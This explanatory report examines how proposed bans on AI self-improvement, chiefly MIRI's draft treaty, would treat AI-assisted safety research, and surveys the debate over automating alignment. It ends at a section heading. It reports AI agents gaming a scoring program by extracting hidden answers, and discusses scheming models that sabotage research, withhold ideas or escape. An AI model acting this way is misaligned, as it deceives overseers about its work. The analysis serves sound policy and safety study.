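# How published proposals banning AI self-improvement treat AI-assisted safety research

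## What the proposals restrict and what counts as AI-assisted safety research

Since 2024, several organisations have published proposals to stop, limit or delay the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an international treaty. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, has written policy plans and draft laws. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, has gathered signatures for open letters. Groups of scientists have agreed on "red lines", meaning AI behaviours or capabilities that should be prohibited.

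AI-assisted safety research is research meant to make AI safer in which an AI system does part of the work, under human direction or alone. In its most automated form, called automated alignment research, AI systems choose, run and interpret most of the work themselves. Whether a ban on AI self-improvement covers AI-assisted safety research depends on the ban's wording and on some technical facts about how developers make and change AI models.

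### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions and notes that nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

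Post-training adjusts the weights after pre-training. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code. Inference means running the finished model. A user types a question and the model computes an answer, but the weights don't change. An AI agent that does research is running in inference, even when it produces a training run for another model. Rules about training therefore apply more easily to what such an agent produces than to the agent itself.

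Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend, is one part of AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes risk assessment in the field, such as evaluating finished systems and estimating the risk of losing control of them. It also includes the specification, design and verification of trustworthy systems. Much of this work involves building or modifying models, though some involves only observing them.

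### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build or improve their successors, which then do the same faster or better. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* stresses that the gains compound, as an AI system makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Many researchers expect the process to end in superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

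*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI self-improvement can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, though the name suggests a single program rewriting its own code. The process counts as self-improvement when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Handing more of a laboratory's work to AI does not by itself meet that test, nor does improving one component if the system gets no better at research.

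There is no settled view on how involved people can be in the loop for it to still count as RSI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 event where a working group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI and soon found it had to clarify the term. One question is whether it is RSI if people still do some steps and AI only speeds up the overall process, which Conitzer remarks already seems true today. Another is whether it is RSI if AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals, which are left to people.

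Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak, human-assisted self-improvement loops arguably already exist, and gives FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples of AI-guided search that discovers new algorithms. A ban on "recursive self-improvement" that doesn't define the term could therefore cover much of what AI companies do now, or nothing that anyone has built yet.

### Why a ban can catch safety work

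Making a model safer usually means changing it. Suppose a developer finds that a model lies to its users, and post-trains it until it stops. The new version is better than the old one in at least one way. If an AI system did part of the work, a clause forbidding AI systems from improving AI systems applies, read literally. Training for honesty and training for skill use the same kind of arithmetic, so inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal which is happening. The two aims also overlap, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both a safer assistant and a more useful AI researcher.

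Safety techniques can also share methods with AI self-improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes two routes to rapid self-improvement. In "recursive software R&D", AI agents improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms. In "recursive learning", a model generates training data, trains on it, becomes better at generating such data, and repeats the cycle. Constitutional AI, an established safety technique, relies on AI models to evaluate other AI systems, so a model's output also helps shape what a model learns. A drafter who wants to ban recursive learning but allow Constitutional AI has to define the difference between them.

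Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could sabotage Constitutional AI by failing to report harmful behaviour in the system it judges. That is a reason to restrict AI-assisted safety work deliberately, and some drafters will want to. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a plan to oversee sufficiently powerful systems with AI as well as human overseers, so a ban that covered AI feedback would remove a tool the company expects to need. People disagree about how far oversight can be delegated to AI and whether automated alignment would work at all.

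### The texts

The proposals differ in kind as much as in content.

- The draft treaty is the work of Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and published it in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* is an informal article-by-article guide to it.
- ControlAI's main text is a policy plan, which Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, announced on 7 October 2024. It has three phases, the first of which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A later campaign plan, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, condenses the policies for lawmakers and reports that the organisation has written draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States.
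- FLI's best-known text on the subject is an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. The report in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. A longer policy essay came from FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, on 5 March of that year.
- Several short statements from 2026 also bear on FLI's position. FLI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. FLI signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a civil society text of 24 September. Four days later FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for limits on RSI in the institute's name. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) followed on 18 November, and glosses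 RSI as "AI that can build itself".
- The scientists' red line on self-improvement comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and according to *AI Safety in China #13* 24 experts signed the result. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open call to governments, followed at the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

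The Statement on Superintelligence is too short to be read as closely as a treaty. Its operative text, as reproduced in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is one sentence of thirty words, while MIRI's report runs to over fifty pages and contains an article of definitions. If a treaty defines its terms and lists its exceptions but still leaves out safety research, the omission is evidence about what the treaty would do. The same omission from the Statement is very little evidence, because the Statement also leaves out who would enforce the prohibition, what counts as development and what would happen to an offender.

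People who sign a statement agree to its wording and perhaps to nothing else. In the press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio adds that scientists must find out how to design systems incapable of harming people, but his comment does not commit the other signatories. Similarly, the doubts about automating alignment research in MIRI's report appear in the discussion before the draft agreement, so they help explain the rules but are not part of them.

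### Five possible answers

There are five possible answers to whether a proposal would permit a particular piece of AI-assisted safety research. The clauses in the table are invented.

| Answer | Meaning | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Express exemption | The text names safety research and takes it out of the ban | "This prohibition does not apply to research on the safety of AI systems." |
| Exempt by scope | The wording does not reach the activity, though the text never names safety research | "No person shall train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP." |
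| Permission by decision | A named authority or person has to approve the case | "The Agency may authorise a prohibited training run that serves a safety purpose." |
| Forbidden by scope | The general wording covers the activity, whatever its purpose | "No AI system shall take part in the training of another AI system." |
| Undecided | The text neither names the activity nor has wording precise enough to settle it | "Governments should restrain dangerous forms of AI self-improvement." |

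An express exemption is likely to protect safety research for longer than an exemption by scope, because it survives a tightening of the general rule. Under an exemption by scope, a small training run that is lawful under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP can become unlawful when someone lowers the limit, even if nobody considered the effect on safety research. However, an express exemption gives every developer a motive to describe its work as safety research. Permission by decision addresses this problem by requiring somebody to examine each claim, but its value to the researcher depends on who decides, how quickly and by what standard.

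"Exempt by scope" and "undecided" are easy to confuse. A study that trains nothing is exempt by scope from a FLOP limit. It may also be exempt from a call to restrain "dangerous" self-improvement, but that is undecided until whoever applies the text agrees that the study is not dangerous. A single text can also treat some activities differently from others, so the activities need to be specified.

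### Six test cases

An AI system can assist safety research by writing code. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives less honest answers to users who flatter it. An AI system writes the code that sorts ten thousand stored answers and draws the graphs. The researcher checks the code and runs it, without changing any model.

In a study of a fixed model, AI agents receive a copy of a finished model and search its internals for patterns that appear when it deceives someone. They run the model many thousands of times and write up what they find, without changing its weights.

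In *AI feedback*, one model reads pairs of answers from a second model and marks the one in each pair that better fits a written list of principles. A training program then adjusts the second model's weights so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones.

In *method search*, AI agents invent ways to train models to be honest, test each one on small models, discard the failures and build on the rest. People choose the problem and read the results. The agents do not work on any large model.

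In successor training, a company's most capable model prepares the data, writes the code and supervises the training run for the model that will replace it. The company instructs it to make the replacement safer, for example less deceptive and easier to correct.

Suppose a safety team working with AI agents looks for a training method that removes deceptive behaviour, and finds one. The method also halves the computation needed to train any model to a given level of ability. This is a dual result, because the team cannot use or publish the safety improvement without the saving in computation.

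These possibilities already have precedents. Method search closely resembles a 2026 experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The company built autonomous agents that proposed, tested and refined ideas on an open research problem, how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers. In a small-scale example of successor training, Conitzer used an ordinary account to ask a commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did both without further guidance, although the new model was far weaker than the one that made it.

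The cases run roughly from least to most troubling for someone who fears RSI. Coding help and the study of a fixed model do not change any model, though both may produce knowledge that somebody later uses in training. AI feedback changes a model using another model's judgment. Method search produces a technique, and successor training produces a whole new system. The dual result raises a different problem, which comes from what the team found and which nobody could have identified from the research plan. The last four cases also leave open how closely people supervise the AI, which under some proposals determines whether the research is restricted.

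### Four things a ban can forbid

A ban can restrict inputs and methods: quantities of computation, concentrations of chips, or particular research techniques. MIRI's draft treaty mainly does this, although its first article prohibits superintelligence as such. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP without judging anyone's intentions, but this also means that a safety project is allowed or prohibited based on its size and technique, even if its purpose is good. Such a ban is unlikely to restrict coding help. It might restrict research that advances both safety and capabilities, because a method that reduces the computation needed for training also weakens any limit expressed in FLOP.

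A proposal could also restrict the function that a system performs. ControlAI's plan, for instance, includes the condition that AIs should not improve other AIs. Under this kind of rule, scale matters less than the task, so AI feedback and method search come close to what the rule prohibits even when the models involved are small. Enforcers need to know what the AI system did, and the drafter has to specify how direct a contribution must be to count as improvement. For example, an AI system that writes a graph-plotting script for a safety researcher contributes to the next model, but only very indirectly.

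A ban on an outcome forbids a kind of system, however people develop it. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence is one example. On its face, it restricts none of the six activities unless they are part of developing superintelligence. The difficulty then becomes predicting whether a few rounds of successor training would lead to superintelligence.

Finally, a ban can target acts done without human approval and allow the same acts with it. The IDAIS red line, for example, covers AI systems that copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from red lines on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and a rule about approval mostly belongs to the second group. A scientist who orders an AI system to train its successor, and helps it do so, may not cross the IDAIS line. However,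 Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A scientist who accepts an agent's forty-page training plan after reading the first page has approved it in some sense, but the red line does not specify whether that is enough.

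## The dispute over automating alignment research

Whether a ban should leave room for AI-assisted safety research depends partly on how much good that research would do. The case for keeping AI help available rests on four premises: alignment research is short of labour, AI systems below the dangerous level can supply some of it, people can check the results, and the help to safety outweighs the help to capabilities (what AI systems are able to do). A drafter can reject one premise without rejecting the others. For example, one who doubts that people can check fully automated alignment research may still see no harm in letting an AI system draw a researcher's graphs.

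### The shortage of researchers

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, capable AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones. Carlsmith fears that the capabilities loop will run on fast and plentiful AI labour while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and few. Humans would then run out of time unless alignment turned out to need little work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he concludes that people who can't use AI for safety must either sharply restrain capabilities development or face a bad outcome.

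Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic describe the same shortage inside a company. In their April 2026 post, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they write that they have far too few people to pursue all the research directions that excite them. Researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

A ban weakens the premise that alignment has too few researchers, because the shortage is relative to the speed of capabilities research. If nobody may build a more capable system for decades, even a small field can get a lot done. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, want a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. Carlsmith lists a sustained global pause as an alternative to automation, though he thinks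 it unwise to rely on getting one.

Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement could fail, either because a country stays outside it or because a member state runs a secret project. World leaders might then have to weigh the risk that the secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would be better placed if alignment research had moved quickly while the agreement held. The case for using AI to speed up safety work during a ban is therefore stronger when the ban is less secure.

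### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, meaning AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and then use its much faster help to build the superintelligence. Humans may even be able to build only the MVP by themselves and need its help to go further.

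Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control from humans could do alignment research as well as top experts. If so, somebody will probably have a system capable of that research for at least some time before any loss of control. That time could be short, though, and such a system could already be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues disagree with the suggestion that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research quickly. They grant that a company with a detailed plan, acting with much more caution than the AI field does today, might succeed. But when they wrote in November 2025, no company had published such a plan, and they call relying on one an "irresponsible gamble". They outline two reasons and note that others have debated the topic at length.

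Their objection about ability is that the alignment problems of superintelligence appear difficult, and early artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which perform at human level in all cognitive domains, may not be able to solve them quickly. More capable AGIs would have a better chance, but creating them carries a greater risk of catastrophic misalignment. If an AI must be dangerously capable to solve alignment, someone has to take that risk to get the AI's help in preventing it.

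Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs could be trusted with this research, because they may be neither aligned nor controllable. The plan works only if the systems are aligned, and so are trying to solve the problem, or if people can get useful labour out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues consider each condition unlikely on its face, and think it would be hard to become justifiably confident that either one holds. The field of AI control studies how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be working against their users.

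Both objections are about AGI and whether automation would justify a shorter halt. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, but they would let people keep using existing models. Someone can therefore accept both objections and still let a present-day model write code for an alignment researcher. The objections do undermine a plan to build a stronger model during the ban because it would be a better alignment researcher.

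### An experiment with AI researchers

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, which closely resembles the method search case, is the best evidence so far on what existing systems can do. They chose weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in which a stronger model must learn a task from a weaker model's often incorrect labels, without seeing the correct answers. The set-up imitates a future in which humans supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main test, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Both models were small, with about half a billion weights in the weaker one and four billion in the stronger one.

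The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with a PGR of 0.23 would then be right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

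Two of the researchers set the human baseline of 0.23 by tuning four methods from earlier papers for seven days. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the problem. Each started from a different, loosely described research direction in an isolated computing environment, and the agents shared findings and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

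Some of their methods are easy to follow. In one, which scored 0.68, the student trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, and then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Others combine many steps, and Wen and colleagues describe a few as alien, meaning humans might not have thought of them.

The comparison with humans somewhat favors the agents. They could build on the researchers' baseline code and invent new methods, while the humans tuned existing ones. The agents also worked 800 hours, more than twice the 336 hours that two people could work in seven days without sleep. But an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, and a company with enough computing power can run thousands of agents at once.

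A program scored most of the output by comparing the agents' predictions with the correct answers. Agents could request scores as often as they liked, which allowed cheating. Some worked out a hidden answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. One trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the copy that happened to score best, and built the next generation on it. On a separate set of coding problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it was correct, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

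The researchers then read the methods, which took them far less time than inventing them would have, and tested two on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a full-sized commercial model, but it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it poorly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the same headline scores.

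The experiment supports the premise that AI below the dangerous level can do alignment research, at least when the results can be scored. It gives mixed support to the premise that people can check the work. The researchers caught the cheating, but on a problem they had chosen because it was easy to grade. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

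### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith's essay came out seven months before MIRI's draft treaty, but it contains a reply to both of MIRI's objections. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they run further experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Humans have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research.

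Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing a model's rate of flattery is number-go-up work, much of interpretability (the study of a model's internals) is normal science, and deciding whether test results show that a new system is safe is largely conceptual. Carlsmith proposes to automate first the work that experiments or formal methods can check. The resulting AI labour could then run very large numbers of experiments on ways of judging the rest. These could include tests of "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too hard to evaluate alone, by splitting it into smaller questions or debating it in front of a human judge. The AI labour could also improve interpretability and methods for catching systems that deceive their developers.

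This partly answers the objection about ability, because the first systems only have to do ordinary experimental work well and in great quantity, not solve the alignment of superintelligence. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. But he assumes that the full route to a safe superintelligence needs conceptual work, so the hardest part of the problem remains for later and probably stronger systems. Scher and colleagues could accept his sequence and still object to that last stage.

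On trust, the reply depends on three conditions that Carlsmith sets himself and thinks people could plausibly fail to meet:

- *Evaluation.* People need an adequate way to judge automated alignment research, above all the part that they can't test by experiment or check formally.
- *Scheming.* Developers must prevent AI systems from secretly working to undermine the research, or get safe, expert-level research even out of systems that are trying to. Carlsmith finds the second option "quite scary". A scheming system could sabotage its work, hold back good ideas or try to escape.
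- *Resources.* Somebody has to provide enough time, computing power, staff and training data. Data is a problem because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback.

Checking the output helps against sabotage, because a reviewer can test a result without trusting its source. It helps much less against withheld ideas, because a reviewer who confirms a flaw that an AI system points out still can't conclude that there are no others just because the system reports none. The resource condition also puts Carlsmith closer to supporters of a ban than his title suggests, since he considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if automation succeeds.

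### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the evaluation condition could fail even if no AI system is scheming. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping human researchers find out whether the next is safe to use. At each step, the researchers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming.

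Nobody can directly test whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm if given the chance, because the test would mean giving it that chance. Researchers instead have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal. These judgments have no clear standard of success, and humans make systematic mistakes about them. Bowkis and colleagues call them "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

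Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow. They also produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

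Combining the evidence is also a problem, even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all indicate that a new agent is not scheming but rest on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the papers mislead exactly when the shared theory is false, the probability is one in ten. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and nobody may know which ones.

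Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies and regard both as unfinished. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones, but to confirm that it had, they would need to be able to judge the hard tasks. Or they could use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgment into easier ones, but somebody would then have to combine the results, and existing methods don't handle evidence with correlated errors. The paper ends with a list of experiments that might help, several of which use AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues are therefore warning about how to automate alignment research, and they hope the work they propose will make automation trustworthy.

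The warning also assumes that developers keep building successors. During an effective ban, a mistaken safety assessment does no immediate harm because nobody may build the system it describes, and other researchers have years to find the mistake. The danger returns when governments decide whether to end the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after alignment researchers have a multi-year record of success and agree on which methods work. If that agreement rested on thousands of AI-written papers that shared a hidden flaw, governments acting in good faith could lift the ban mistakenly.

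### Whether capabilities would gain more

One objection to the premise about the balance of benefits is that capabilities research may be easier to automate. A capabilities team trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team rarely gets such clear feedback, and Bowkis and colleagues consider fuzzy tasks particularly common in alignment research. Failure also has different consequences. A training method that doesn't work costs money, and the team tries another, but a team that wrongly concludes that a very powerful system is safe may not get a second attempt.

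*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a test that illustrates how quickly AI can improve at work with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. No alignment result shows a comparable rise. The weak-to-strong experiment came close to its maximum score, but the tested method then brought no measurable gain in a commercial model.

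Carlsmith replies that poor evaluation also holds back capabilities research. AI systems cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities work depends on, and they flatter researchers who ask them to assess plans. Companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies have to solve the same problems, so alignment researchers should be able to borrow the solutions. But he acknowledges that capabilities research could speed up before the solutions arrive, and that an error that costs a business some money might be catastrophic in alignment.

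Without any restriction, AI help that is equally available to both kinds of research probably favours capabilities. If a ban makes capabilities research illegal and the law works, AI systems can lawfully speed up only safety research. Capabilities would then advance through leakage, either from safety findings that also make models more capable or from capabilities work labelled as safety. This leakage could be large, since Carlsmith himself notes that scalable oversight is central to capabilities research too. One of the most useful subjects for automated alignment researchers is therefore also one of the hardest to exempt safely.

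### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By the second half of 2026, AI systems did most of the coding and much of the experimental work at Anthropic, the company that published the most about this, while people still chose the goals. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

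The models were weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice and asked various models what they would have done. Another AI system, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

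Outside measurements, reviewed in an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, give a less settled picture. The report finds good support for the claim that companies are automating more and more of their research, and cites a simple forecast by the evaluation organisation METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation. The report finds weaker evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress since its Mythos models, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

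At companies where AI writes most of the code, it presumably also writes much of the code that safety researchers use. A ban on all AI assistance would take away tools that these researchers now use every day, and they would have to go back to working as they did in 2023 or 2024.

### Pacing instead of a ban

Several groups that take the danger of self-improvement seriously prefer "pacing", which means slowing the riskiest AI development when necessary and letting the rest continue. They give AI different roles in safety work, and some hardly mention its role.

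Anthropic's June essay sets out three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work under human direction, or AI systems build their own successors. The company thinks the second is the most likely on present evidence. In that future, people and AI systems do research together and build the tools needed to verify what AI produces. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in the third. Models might discover solutions humans have not reached, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

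The essay therefore supports having the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can catch up. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would help much less because another company would take the lead. A credible pause would also need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The essay does not specify whether AI systems would continue doing alignment research during the pause, though one stated purpose of the pause is to give that research time.

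On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026). In the full text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories call for the ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would allow more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

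The letter mentions neither alignment research nor AI's part in it. Read literally, "automated AI development" could include AI agents that invent safer training methods. The signatories probably don't want to stop such work, since they include Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiment. MIRI's Nate Soares criticised the letter for understating the danger and doubted that human security measures would help once self-improvement was seriously under way. A commenter quoted by thezvi gives a reason to combine a slowdown with AI help. The commenter used to think delay pointless, but now thinks six more months might decide the outcome because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster.

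IFP has the most developed account of pacing. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its computing power and staff away from those activities. The resources would go either into spreading existing AI through the economy or into research that makes further automation safer. Such research includes model alignment and "societal resilience", for example better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics.

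Under this plan, safety research gains resources when the risk rises, whereas a general ban on AI improving AI could take resources away from it. The report does not specify how much of the safety research AI systems should do, or what happens when that research is itself one of the risky automated activities. IFP says that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under pacing than they do today, and it does not aim for a standstill.

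Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes furthest in relying on AI for alignment. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted rapid AI progress. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the new text as a wish list rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A calls for an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even the slowdown would transform the world, with economic output potentially doubling every year.

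Under Plan A, AI development continues while AI systems help with alignment research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by an outside writer, describes AI systems becoming better aligned as the research advances and in turn helping to improve it. Humans hand over control only once they are certain that the systems are fully aligned. This makes Plan A a direct alternative to MIRI's halt, which would stop development before AGI. Plan A relies on a long period with AI at roughly human level, but Scher and colleagues expect systems at that level to be either too weak to solve the alignment problem or impossible to trust.

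In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors says that many people would have access to such systems for many years and would hopefully make progress. The author also agrees that it may be very difficult to make AI systems philosophically competent enough for the later stages, and regrets that the team did not think about this more carefully.

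## MIRI's limits on training runs and research methods

MIRI's draft treaty limits how much computation may be used to train a model and which ways of building AI anyone may study. None of its fifteen articles distinguishes research by AI systems from research by people, so a safety project that uses AI agents has to meet the same conditions as one that doesn't.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. Nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use FLOP as a substitute and describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would administer the limits. An Executive Council would oversee the CTB. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either country could veto the CTB's decisions.

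### The limits on training

Article IV divides training runs into three bands.

| | New model | Post-training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| No report or approval | Below 10²² FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP |
| Approval and monitoring | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP |
| Prohibited | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, which includes training a chatbot to be honest. Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the limits without the CTB's authorisation, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A safety team therefore could not defend such a run by proving that it had good intentions.

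The top limit is below the scale of leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about four times that much computation. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications. Alignment researchers could still study these models and modify them on a small scale.

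A developer planning a run in the middle band must give the CTB all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and either side can demand changes. Once training starts, the CTB can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

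The run may also use only techniques on the CTB's AI Technique Whitelist. This is a serious obstacle for safety research, because a new technique isn't on the list. Scher and colleagues would even treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence of restricted research. A team could develop a new kind of honesty training on small models, but would have to get the CTB to list it before trying it above 10²² FLOP. Such trials matter because a method that works on small models may not work on larger ones, as Anthropic found in its weak-to-strong experiment.

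Paragraph 4 of Article IV lets the CTB authorise carve-outs from the limits for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the CTB will approve runs in the middle band. MIRI's summary of May 2026 describes the "safety evaluations" category more loosely, as "narrow safety" purposes.

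The difference in wording could matter. An evaluation usually runs a model without training it, so most evaluations need no exception from a limit on training. The carve-out would help evaluators who do have to train, such as those who fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous skill. Training a model to be safer is a different activity. The Director-General might consider it safe, but no researcher is entitled to that finding, and the United States or China could veto it. Paragraph 4 gives permission only through such a decision, but it is the closest the draft comes to an exemption for safety research.

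### An experiment with 10²¹ FLOP

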